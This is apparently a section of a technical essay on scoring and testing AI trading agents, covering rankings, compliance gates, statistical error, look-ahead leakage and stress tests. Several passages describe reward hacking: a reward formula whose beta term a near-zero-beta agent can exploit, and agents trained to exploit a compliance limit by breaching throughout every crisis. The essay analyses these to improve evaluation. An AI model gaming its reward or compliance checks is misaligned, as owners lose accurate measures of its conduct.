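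The equal-weight portfolio ranks above the learner once the weight exceeds about 0.52, and above the allocator until the weight reaches about 1.58.

| Weight | Unconstrained learner | Equal weights | Allocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **86.8** | 67.3 | 58.1 |
| 1 | 19.5 | **62.3** | 58.1 |
| 2 | −76.7 | 55.1 | **58.1** |

The weight is also meaningless without its units. As annual rates, the learner's return is roughly 15.5% and the allocator's 8.9%, which lowers the break-even weight to about 0.07. An evaluator using a weight of 0.3 would therefore choose the learner based on total returns but the allocator based on annual returns.

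Some reasonable agents cannot rank first at any weight. Suppose another agent returned 85% and broke the mandate on 50% of days. None of the six beats it on both measures, but it outscores the learner only at weights above 0.66 and the equal-weight portfolio only at weights below 0.36. At every weight, at least one of those two scores higher than it does.

### How the market moves the break-even weight

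The break-even weight is the gap in return divided by the gap in violation rate. The gap in violation rate comes from what the agents held, but the gap in return also depends on how prices moved afterwards. If shares had done worse, the learner would have earned less with the same portfolios and the same violation rate. At a return of 70%, the break-even weight would have been 0.12. At a return below 58.1%, the allocator would have scored higher even at a weight of zero.

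The test period favoured equities, so the figure of 0.60 partly reflects the stock market from 2021 to 2026. The study's other unconstrained learner, which received the regime label, broke the mandate on 97.9% of days but earned only 92.2%. Its break-even weight against the allocator is lower, at 0.35, even though it complied with the mandate slightly less often than the first learner.

An agent's owner should base the weight given to breaches on the harm a breach would cause, such as a fine or a lost client, and fix that weight before seeing any returns.

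### A gate

An evaluator who uses a gate sets a limit, discards every agent that exceeds it, and ranks the rest on return or another measure. This assumes that no return can make up for exceeding the limit, and that all results within the limit are equally acceptable. Research on safe reinforcement learning often works this way. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated control tasks, defines the best policy as the one with the highest reward within the cost limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that two competing methods earned better returns in navigation tasks, but faults them for not finding a policy that met the limit.

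A gate that rejects violation rates above 10% removes the unconstrained learner and the reward-penalty agent. Of the four rows left, the equal-weight portfolio has the best return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown, so it comes first however the owner ranks those measures. Yet it breaks the mandate on every crisis day, because its 50% in equities exceeds the crisis cap of 30%. It passes the gate only because crises made up 7.2% of the test, and it would have failed if they had made up 12%.

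Its lead over the allocator also comes from those breaches. The two hold the same portfolio in bull and bear markets, so the 11.4-point difference in return must have arisen on the 97 crisis days. Ranking the survivors by return therefore rewarded breaches that the gate should have caught.

Calculating a separate violation rate for each regime reveals the problem. With a 10% limit in every regime, only the allocator passes. With a 20% limit on crisis days, the safety-term agent with λ = 0.10 passes and the one with λ = 0.15 fails, even though the agent that fails has the lower overall violation rate.

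The evaluator should also separate the failure rates by rule. The equal-weight portfolio breaks only one of the six rules, so averaging over all rules and days gives a failure rate of 1.2%. A table of six rules by three regimes would contain 17 zeros and one entry of 100%, for the equity cap in crises.

Even that table would look the same for a portfolio that held 31% in equities on every crisis day, although that portfolio would breach the limit by only 1 percentage point, compared with 20 for equal weights.

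A gate also treats nearly identical results very differently. At a limit of 5%, the agent with λ at 0.15 passes with 4.8% and the one with λ at 0.10 fails with 6.0%, though Yıldız and colleagues do not consider this difference meaningful. Multiplying by a compliance rate avoids this abrupt cutoff, but the result is no longer a gate. Zhao and colleagues call the hard-rule pass rate in their combined score a gate, yet a model that broke hard rules in half its rounds and satisfied every preference would still score 0.5.

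### A strict order of priorities

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a strict, or lexicographic, order for policies, in which the second objective is used only to choose among the policies that maximise the first, and so on down the list. This method assumes that no gain on a lower-priority objective can make up for any loss on a higher-priority one.

If the agents are ranked by violation rate, with return used only to break ties, the allocator ranks first, followed by the safety-term agents with λ at 0.15 and 0.10, the equal-weight portfolio, the reward-penalty agent and the unconstrained learner. Return doesn't affect this ranking because no two violation rates are equal. The equal-weight portfolio earned 27.4 points more than the agent with λ at 0.10 but ranks below it because its violation rate is 1.2 points higher.

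A weighted sum gives the same ranking of these six rows only if w is above about 23, and adding an agent whose violation rate is closer to another's could raise that threshold. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward can express such preferences.

Fixing this by counting small differences as ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose violation rates within 2 points of each other count as tied, and return breaks the tie. Equal weights beat λ = 0.10 on return, and λ = 0.10 beats λ = 0.15 on return. But λ = 0.15 beats equal weights because its violation rate is 2.4 points lower. Fixed bands, such as 0% to 5% and 5% to 10%, prevent this circularity, but a tiny difference in violation rate can again decide the ranking when two agents fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

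Another version sets a threshold for each priority and moves on to the next once an agent has met it. For example, the evaluator might require no breaches on crisis days, then a drawdown of at most 25%, and then the highest return. This method is easy to apply to finished test results but difficult to use in training. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier training methods had no theoretical guarantees because the Bellman equation, which most value estimates rely on, does not apply to them. Some of these methods also failed to reach the goal of the task.

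### A Pareto comparison

A Pareto comparison removes an agent only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It needs no weights or limits, only agreement on which direction is better for each measure. However, it often leaves several agents to choose from.

Equal weights beat the reward-penalty agent on return, overall violation rate and drawdown, and the allocator beats both safety-term agents on the same measures. That leaves the owner to choose among the unconstrained learner, equal weights and the allocator.

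Each extra measure makes it harder to remove a row. Adding the crisis violation rate brings back the reward-penalty agent, which did better than equal weights in crises and earned 0.6 points more than the allocator. Adding tail loss brings back both safety-term agents, whose average losses on the worst days were 1.65% and 1.67%, compared with the allocator's 1.69%. All six rows then remain, some because of tiny differences.

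An agent can also avoid elimination by doing best on only one measure. In the influencer experiment of Liu and colleagues, TD3+BC lost 2% on X and had an unsupported entry rate of 0.79, but no other method beat it on every measure because its 8% drawdown was the smallest. An account left in cash would have beaten it on return, drawdown and unsupported entries, so simple alternatives like this are worth including in the comparison.

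The method can be decisive when there are few measures. In the rule-book test of Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat GPT-5.4, Qwen3-Max and Grok-4.20 on return, drawdown and hard-rule pass rate. The only other model that remains in contention is Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had a pass rate of 0.888 against DeepSeek's 0.877.

Qu and Chen set a similar standard for their five behaviour scores. They would call a model superior only if it led consistently across the scores and across sub-periods, and no model did. They also publish a composite, the average of each model's percentile ranks, but warn that adding or removing models changes it. Suppose agent A beats B on discipline and B beats A on coherence, so they tie on the composite. A third agent is then added that falls between them on discipline and below both on coherence. A now ranks first on discipline and second on coherence, while B ranks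 last and first, so A has the higher composite even though neither agent's raw scores have changed.

### Which breaches have a price

A gate is most justified when an instruction is a duty, such as a legal limit or a promise to a client. With a weighted score, a large enough profit can offset any breach. Profit depends partly on the market, so breaches are easier to offset in a boom. The harm from a breach may also never appear in the account, for example if the manager loses a licence.

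Partial credit can also reward an agent that fails at its main task. *FinSkillBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can check a portfolio against four to six limits. The score is 0.4 for the correct overall verdict plus 0.6 times the share of limits that the agent classified correctly. If a portfolio breaks one limit out of five, an agent that reports no breaches still scores 0.48, even though it missed the only breach.

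The case for weights is that many limits are rough guesses. An owner who chose a cap of 30% might have accepted 31% just as readily, and would hardly reject an agent that earned far more because it held 30.1% for one afternoon. A gate ignores the size of a breach and what the agent gained by it. It also favours inactive agents, which stay within most limits easily.

Each argument is right about some instructions. An instruction belongs in a gate if the owner would accept no sum of money for a breach. Otherwise, the sum the owner would accept gives the weight. If an agent follows an influencer, its owner would usually accept no sum for trading against the stated direction, but would accept one, probably small, for holding 5% instead of 6%. Liu and colleagues similarly call reversals and unsupported entries "hard betrayal" and treat baseline deviation as softer drift.

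### When the score becomes the training target

Designers also combine measures in the reward that an agent learns from. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, argue that a single measure invites *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score in a way the designer did not want. Their reward has four parts:

R = w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio

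Downside deviation measures the typical size of losses. Differential return is the account's average return above a benchmark, divided by β, the account's sensitivity to the market. The Treynor ratio is the annual return above the risk-free rate, also divided by β. The designer chooses the weights by training agents with different combinations and comparing the results.

Dividing by β creates a new loophole, because an agent with a small return can earn a high reward if its β is close to zero. Suppose all four weights are 0.25, the benchmark earns 10% a year and the risk-free rate is zero. An agent that earns 15% with a β of 1 and a daily downside deviation of 1% has a reward of about 0.07. An agent that earns 2% with a β of 0.05 and a downside deviation of 0.1% has a reward of about 0.10, because its Treynor ratio is 0.40. The second agent scores higher although it trailed the benchmark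 by eight percentage points. Srivastava and colleagues assume that β is typically between 0.3 and 3, but their agent can take long, short or neutral positions, which can bring β close to zero.

The reward also contains no term for compliance, so a profitable breach of a constraint raises it. Adding more financial measures would not change that. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that a linear weighted sum is always equivalent to a single reward, so an agent can exploit it like any other reward.

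Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, observe that anyone judged by a measure, including a fund manager, has a reason to game it. Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in the journal article of the same title, show that gaming can greatly affect popular measures even when trading is expensive, and that a manipulation-proof measure exists under certain conditions. This measure resembles the average of a power utility function, which counts a loss more heavily than an equal gain. With the function −1/(1 + r)², for example, a 10% gain adds 0.17 and a 10% loss subtracts 0.23. But the measure uses only returns, so it would still favour an agent that profited from breaking its instructions.

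Agents can also learn to exploit compliance scores when trained on them. An agent trained to maximize return with breaches on at most 10% of days could break the mandate throughout every crisis in the study and still be 2.8 percentage points below the limit. In the milder safe-harbor effect, agents met every limit but hardly responded to the market regime. An evaluator should therefore keep some checks, such as breach depth and average holdings in each regime, out of the training objective.

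### A worked scorecard

A scorecard can use pass/fail gates for duties and report separate figures for everything else. Suppose the owner of the mandate portfolio allows no breaches in any regime, limits maximum drawdown to 25%, and uses the rule-based allocator as the reference policy.

Before filling in the scorecard, the evaluator should check that each agent completed the test. The highest Sharpe ratio in Qu and Chen's backtest, 9.82, came from a model that finished only 5 of 26 rounds. Returns should also be net of trading costs. In Cai and colleagues' two-month test with daily trading, Qwen3-Max earned 7.4% before costs and 4.8% after, while an S&P 500 fund earned 5.8%. The returns below, however, are before costs.

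| | Equal weights | Safety term, λ = 0.15 | Rule-based allocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits: violation rate in the worst regime | 100% (crisis) | 25.2% (crisis) | 0% |
| Hard limits: typical depth of breach | 20 points | 4.6 points | none |
| Deviation from the reference in crises | 20 points | at least 7 points | 0 |
| Drawdown (limit 25%) | 20.2% | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| Return against the reference | +11.4 points | −18.3 points | 0 |
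| Proposals that needed correction | 7.2% | 4.8% | 0% |

The hard limits come first because they can end the comparison. Only the allocator passes them. Equal weights and the safety-term agent both fail, and the safety-term agent also exceeds the drawdown limit on average. If none had passed, the right conclusion would have been to deploy none of them, not even the one that failed by the smallest margin.

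Each hard limit also needs its own entry in the full report. *FinSkillBench* has a useful format that lists the type of limit, whether the portfolio passed, the worst offender, the actual value and the limit. For equal weights, the important entry would be "maximum equities in a crisis, fail, 50% held, limit 30%". The evaluator can add the number of days over the limit, which is 97 out of 97.

The deviation line gives the active share relative to the reference. In a crisis, the allocator moves 20% of the portfolio out of equities, so equal weights deviate by 20 points. The average over the whole test is only 1.4 points, so the table gives the crisis figure. The safety-term agents held 23% in equities in crises, compared with the allocator's 30%, so they deviated by at least 7 points, but in the cautious direction. An owner might reasonably penalise that deviation only lightly.

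Judging returns requires a fair benchmark. The S&P 500 fund in the mandate study returned 100.5%, but it broke the mandate every day, so trailing it is weak evidence of poor skill. Even a lead over a suitable index can come from exposure to the general market or to broad styles, such as buying recent winners. In Zhu and colleagues' test on Chinese shares, GPT-5.5 had the second-highest return of ten models but ranked sixth after a statistical model removed these effects.

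Reporting each measure separately lets owners with different limits reuse the results. An owner with a drawdown limit of 21% would reject the allocator, whose drawdown was 21.1%. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) similarly argues that an agent that keeps its objectives separate in training can adapt more easily when its goals change.

The last line shows how often an enforcement layer would have to correct the agent's proposals. Corrections usually change later proposals, so the evaluator has to rerun the test with the layer on to find the share corrected. In the mandate study, the agents' inputs did not include their own holdings, so corrections would not have changed their later proposals, and the violation rate is the share that the layer would have corrected.

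Correcting the proposals would still change the account's return. Holding equal weights and applying a layer that picks the nearest permitted portfolio is the same strategy as the allocator, so correcting 7.2% of the proposals would have lowered the return from 69.5% to 58.1%. An owner who plans to use such a layer should judge the return and drawdown of the corrected account, because equal weights could not have earned 69.5% within the mandate.

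## How much evidence a test result provides

Every figure on a scorecard is an estimate from one stretch of market history, and some are much more reliable than others. In their mandate study, Yıldız and colleagues tested their agents on about 1,345 trading days. That is long enough to show that the safety term prevented more breaches than the reward penalty they tried, but far too short to show that the rule-based allocator, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.80, invested better than the safety-term agents, which averaged 0.60.

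A breach is easier to see than skill because it appears in the holdings on the day it happens. Skill produces only a small average gain, perhaps 0.05% a day, which is hard to detect among price movements of 1% or more.

### The error in a Sharpe ratio

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far a measured Sharpe ratio is likely to be from the true one. If the returns are independent and normally distributed, the standard error for T returns is about

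SE = √[(1 + SR²/2) / T]

An annual ratio of 0.8 is a daily ratio of 0.0504. Over 1,345 days, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0273 for the daily ratio, and multiplying by √252 gives 0.43 for the annual ratio. The 95% confidence interval is 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.43, or roughly −0.05 to 1.65, so more than five years of data don't quite rule out a true ratio of zero.

When the Sharpe ratio (SR) is estimated from daily returns, the SR²/2 term in the formula for its standard error is so small that the standard error of the annualized ratio is close to 1 divided by the square root of the number of years.

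| Length of test | Standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| 50 trading days | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 1.0 |
| 5.3 years | 0.43 |
| 25 years | 0.2 |

Recording returns every hour instead of every day would hardly help, because the error depends on how many years the test covers.

The formula is too optimistic when returns are positively correlated over time, because losses then tend to follow losses and annual volatility is higher than the usual conversion from daily or monthly figures implies. Lo found that the usual conversion can overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting for the correlation can change the ranking of funds dramatically.

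### Comparing two agents on the same days

The gap between 0.80 and 0.60 is less than half the standard error of either ratio. A paired comparison is more precise, because both portfolios traded the same funds on the same days and many market movements affected them equally. For two portfolios with modest Sharpe ratios, the error of the difference is about

√[2(1 − ρ) / years]

where ρ is the correlation between their returns. In the mandate study, this would be 0.61 for unrelated returns and 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9. A gap of 0.2 would still be only about one standard error. The correlation would have to exceed 0.97 for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level.

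*Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2008) shows that the traditional test for a difference between two Sharpe ratios is invalid when extreme returns are more frequent than under a normal distribution, or when volatile days cluster. Both are common in financial markets. Ledoit and Wolf propose an alternative test, which has four steps.

1. Pair the two agents' returns for each day.
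2. Draw blocks of consecutive days at random, allowing repeats, until the artificial record is as long as the real one.
3. Calculate the difference in Sharpe ratios and its standard error in the artificial record.
4. Repeat this many times to build a confidence interval for the real difference. If the interval excludes zero, the two ratios differ.

Drawing whole blocks keeps runs of volatile days together, and drawing pairs preserves the link between the two agents.

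### What zero breaches can prove

Suppose an agent breaks a limit with probability p each day, independently of other days. The chance of no breach in n days is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no breach in n days can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

Testing an agent's compliance takes much less data than measuring its skill. The mandate study had 97 crisis days, and an agent with no breach on any of them would have a true breach rate on crisis days below about 3.1%. A Sharpe ratio estimated from the same 97 days, less than five months of trading, would have a standard error of 1.6.

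A rate of 3.1% would still allow about eight days in breach during a year of crisis. If the owner requires that a breach never happen, no finite test can prove that the requirement is met. The evidence for the allocator comes from its code rather than from test results, because the code can choose only permitted portfolios.

The bound is also too low when days depend on each other, as they usually do. An agent that holds too many shares on Monday will probably still hold them on Tuesday. Yıldız and colleagues counted an average of 18 days within the first three days of a crisis, which suggests about six crises. If an agent behaves the same way throughout each crisis, the test has six observations instead of 97. Solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 gives a bound of 39% of crises. The real bound is between 3% and 39%, depending on how much the agent's behavior varies within a crisis.

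Trade records have the same problem. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) uses six months of records from two groups of agents. It reports that counting each position separately made confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day share the same market. Since the width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, intervals that narrow would require about six times as much data as the agents produced. The paper's rule is to count market days instead of trades.

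Large differences in compliance are visible despite these problems. Yıldız and colleagues compared the safety term with the reward penalty across five pairs of agents, with the same random seed used within each pair. The two methods' violation rates differed by 28.6 percentage points (p = 0.001), a gap that would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good. The test accounts for chance in training, but not for the possibility that the gap would differ in another market period.

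### Market exposure instead of skill

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested whether language models earn more than their exposure to the market (beta) would bring. *Alpha* is the return left after subtracting what the account's exposures would have earned. In this study, the exposures were to the whole market, small companies, growth shares and recent winners.

Six models from four vendors traded 56 large US stocks in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of January to November 2026. They made trading decisions once every five trading days, and their orders were filled at the next day's opening price, with trading costs included. The study covers 91 runs.

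| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's average return | 8.1% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |

The trend rule, based on moving averages of prices, beat every model in 2020 and 2026. In 2022, five of the six models beat the rule. They had no measurable skill at picking shares that year either, but the agents kept more than half their money out of shares on average.

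None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This alone is weak evidence that the agents lacked skill, because the alpha of a typical run had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% or more would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs, −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, is stronger evidence that they had little skill.

Wang also replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same sector and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of the random ones, where 50 means no skill. The six models ranged from a small open-weight model to mid-size commercial ones, and all used public prices and headlines. The result does not rule out skill in the strongest models or in agents with better information.

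Sampling error was as large in practice as Lo's formula predicts. The 95% interval for a typical run's Sharpe ratio, based on about a year of data, was 3.9 wide. Two runs that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

A smaller experiment in the same study shows how much easier it is to measure whether an agent follows an instruction than how the instruction affects its return. Wang added one rule to the prompt of GPT-5.6 Luna, telling it to hold at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or hostile. Across six pairs of runs with and without the rule, the share of the account in stocks was lower with the rule in every pair, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. The return changed by −5.6 points, with an interval from −19.4 to +4.5. Six pairs were enough to show that the agent responded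 to the rule, but not whether the rule lowered the return.

### One training method, five seeds

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can vary even more between runs. In *Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation*, Djomo Goïmba (2026) trained the same agent five times on the shares of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet, changing only the random seed. Training used data from January 2018 to July 2024, and the test covered the next 412 trading days.

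| Seed | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 | 132.6% | 1.78 | 29.0% |
| 123 | 74.3% | 1.29 | 31.0% |
| 789 | 35.5% | 0.69 | 32.5% |
| 42 | 10.1% | 0.34 | 29.4% |
| 999 | −11.4% | −0.16 | 28.6% |
| Average | 48.2% | 0.79 | 30.1% |
| Equal weights | 33.6% | 0.83 | 26.5% |
| Minimum variance | 52.3% | 0.91 | 19.3% |

The minimum-variance portfolio, which uses a standard formula to keep volatility low, beat the average agent on all three measures. Reporting only the best seed would have overstated the average return by 84.4 percentage points and the average Sharpe ratio by 0.99. Drawdowns varied much less across the five seeds, and all were deeper than the equal-weight portfolio's. The spread in returns was similar to that of the agents without a safety term in the mandate study.

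More seeds would give a better estimate of the average agent's performance, but all of them would trade through the same 412 days. By Lo's formula, a Sharpe ratio from this test has a standard error of about 0.8 from market variation alone, and adding seeds would not reduce it.

Prompted models need repeated runs too. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) had four language models build programs that predict futures returns, and gave each model the same ten prompts five times. For seven of the ten prompts, the choice of model explained less than half of the variation in the results.

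### Rankings that reversed in invented futures

A ranking of agents from past data may not hold in a different market. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine artificial futures, each running from July 2026 to the end of 2035 and following a crisis, such as a blockade of oil shipments, a debt crisis or a nuclear escalation. The agents could trade 15 assets, including share indices, commodities and cryptocurrencies.

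Luo and colleagues combined two agent designs with two language models, which gave four agents and 36 runs. They first replayed each agent's learned strategy on the 2020–2026 data it had learned from and ranked the four by return. They then let the agents trade and keep learning in each future.

The historical ranking was a poor predictor of the rankings in the nine futures. The median rank correlation was −0.80, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, and the historical winner came first in only one future. Luo and colleagues ranked only four agents and used one seed per run, so the exact correlation means little, but the results give no evidence that the winner on past data was the safest choice.

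Two simple rules each beat 31 of the 36 agent runs. One reset the portfolio to equal weights every ten trading days, and the other put less money into more volatile assets. The method that generated the prices may favour regular rebalancing, which would make part of the equal-weight rule's advantage artificial. Buying equal amounts and never rebalancing beat only three runs.

One run returned 86.3% even though its library of trading signals had become empty and its holdings had drifted towards equal weights. An owner who had paid for an agent that kept researching the market would not have noticed the problem from the return alone.

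### Gaps in 18 published studies

In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of language models that trade. They checked each study for six kinds of evidence: when information became available, what the model might have memorized, how its researchers chose the assets, what trading cost, how they chose the final version, and whether they reported separate results for different market conditions. This gave 108 judgments, including some that a criterion did not apply.

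No study gave adequate evidence on any of the first five. The review gives inconsistent counts of the studies that met the standard on the sixth, with four in its text and six in its table. In eight of the ten studies with real prices and complete dates, every continuous test was shorter than a year. By Lo's formula, the Sharpe ratios from those eight studies would have standard errors above 1.

These gaps in reporting don't prove that the returns were wrong. Xu and colleagues also chose the 18 studies by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Still, a reader of these studies could not rule out the ordinary explanations for a high return.

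### Information from the future

*Look-ahead leakage* occurs when a backtest gives an agent information that nobody had at the time. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good company news and sells it short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.067% when he matched them by the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed, because the first test let the rule trade on them at a closing price set before they came out.

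Leakage distorts returns most directly, but it can also distort deviation. An agent with leaked information about a coming crash can sell in time to meet a crisis limit, which it could not do in real trading. The evaluator can also introduce leakage by using later prices to label crises, because the limits then change on days when the data available at the time could not have shown that a change was due.

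A language model's memory of the test period can also affect a test result. Without market data, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses about how shares had moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the true movements, compared with 0.25 for movements after its training data ended. In Wang's test, real company names and dates did not improve the agents' stock picking, but they raised the agents' market exposure in 38 of 43 pairs of runs. A change in exposure can easily determine whether an account stays under an equity cap.

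OpenPM, the portfolio test described earlier, requires every record shown to an agent to have existed when it decided. Wang's benchmark checks for leaks by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, future information has leaked. The choice of day matters because an agent that decides weekly sees nothing on most days. When Wang planted leaks, checks on fixed days missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs. Checks on the agent's decision days caught all 48 planted leaks.

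### Trading costs

For a fixed list of trades, leaving out trading costs inflates the return but hardly changes the deviation measures, which depend on positions. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of one trading system whose Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

Trading costs matter most for agents that trade heavily. Djomo Goïmba's agents replaced an average of 30.5% of the portfolio each day. At the study's charge of 0.1%, they would spend about 7.7% of the account a year on trading, compared with 0.1% for the equal-weight portfolio.

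Trading costs can also change what an agent does. An agent trained without them has no reason to avoid small trades, so it may adjust its position every day to follow a reference policy closely. With realistic costs it might let the position drift, which would raise its baseline deviation. Subtracting costs afterwards corrects the return on the recorded trades, but finding out how the agent would have behaved requires a new run.

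### The best of many attempts

If a developer tries many versions of an agent and reports the best one, the result is partly luck. Suppose 20 independent agents have no skill, so their true Sharpe ratios are all zero. In a one-year test, the highest measured ratio will average about 1.9. In a test as long as the mandate study, it will average about 0.8, which is what the allocator achieved.

The number of attempts depends on how the developer chooses which result to report. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings give 12 versions, and five runs of each give 60 results. A developer who picks the version with the best average chooses among 12, while one who picks the best single run chooses among 60. Repeating the runs shows how much they vary but does not correct for picking the best. In FinMem, one of the reviewed systems, the risk setting was chosen because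 it had the highest return in the test period itself.

Choosing among versions of an agent by their test results can distort both return and deviation from intent. The version with the lowest violation rate in the test will look more compliant than it later proves to be. Choosing by return can also make actual compliance worse, because it favours agents whose breaches happened to raise their returns. Evaluators can correct for this by choosing an agent on one period, testing it once on a later period, and reporting how many versions they tried.

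### Random validation days

Developers usually set aside validation data to check an agent during development. Picking the validation days at random is a mistake when the agent predicts returns over several days. In an experiment by Bencsik and colleagues, the target was the return over the next 20 trading days. Targets for neighbouring days share 19 of their 20 days, so an agent trained on Monday and Wednesday has nearly seen the answer for Tuesday.

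Scores in this experiment are correlations between predictions and outcomes, and the typical agent scored slightly above 0.1 on later data. In 26 of the 28 runs that validated on random days, the reported score was more than 0.2 too high. The median error was −0.009 in the 115 runs that kept the days in order. The usual solution is to validate on a later period, after a gap at least as long as the time each prediction covers.

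This mainly inflates expected returns. Checking a cap on equities requires no prediction, so overlapping targets do not affect the check itself. But validating on random days can still make compliance look too good if the agent trained on the days before and after each validation day. It then meets its limits in crises it has already learned from, which is weak evidence of how it will handle a new one. No study described here has measured the size of this effect.

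Even a test on a proper later period can give a misleading result. Of the valid runs, 96% had a negative score on the validation period that Bencsik and colleagues supplied, yet 98% scored above zero in all four one-year periods that followed.

### Quiet test periods

The equal-weight portfolio in the mandate study broke its limits only in crises, so its violation rate would have been zero in a test without a crisis.

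The 3/n bound applies only to conditions like those tested. After 126 calm days without a breach, an evaluator could calculate that the true breach rate is below 2.4%. That would be correct for calm days, but the portfolio's breach rate in a crisis is 100%.

Drawdown limits are easy to pass in a quiet market. Suppose an owner sets a 20% limit and the agent only holds an S&P 500 fund. In Wang's three periods, the fund's largest falls were 8.9% in 2026, 24.5% in 2022 and 33.7% in 2020. The agent would pass in 2026 and fail in the other two periods, even though its behavior was the same in all three. A test in a quiet period can miss breaches that happen only under stress, but it will still catch an agent that ignores its limits every day, as the unconstrained agents did in the mandate study.

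### Stress periods and simulated crises

An evaluator can test the agent on past crises and report a separate violation rate for each. This shows how the agent behaves when the limits matter, but few crises are available. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks its limits in fewer than 5% of crises, an evaluator would need 59 independent crises without a breach. Language models may also have memorized the older ones from their training data.

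Replaying one crash from many starting portfolios can show, for example, that an agent sells in time when it starts with 40% in equities but not when it starts with 80%. However, all the replays share one price history, so they don't count as separate crises.

Simulation can supply both the number and the variety of crises that a test needs. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) describes an artificial market in which the evaluator sets how often crises occur, how severe they are, how long they last and how hard they are to detect. No model can have memorised these crises. The evaluator also knows the true market regime on every day, and so can tell whether an agent broke a limit because it noticed the crisis late or because it responded badly.

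Tests on simulated prices are more useful for measuring compliance than returns. The return depends on how the designer generated the prices, as the strong results for rebalancing in *FORESIGHT-9* illustrate, but a portfolio with 50% in equities breaks a 30% cap whatever prices do next. The simulation still has to give the agent realistic information, because an agent that recognises an artificial crisis with clear warning signs may miss a real one that starts with a few ordinary bad days.
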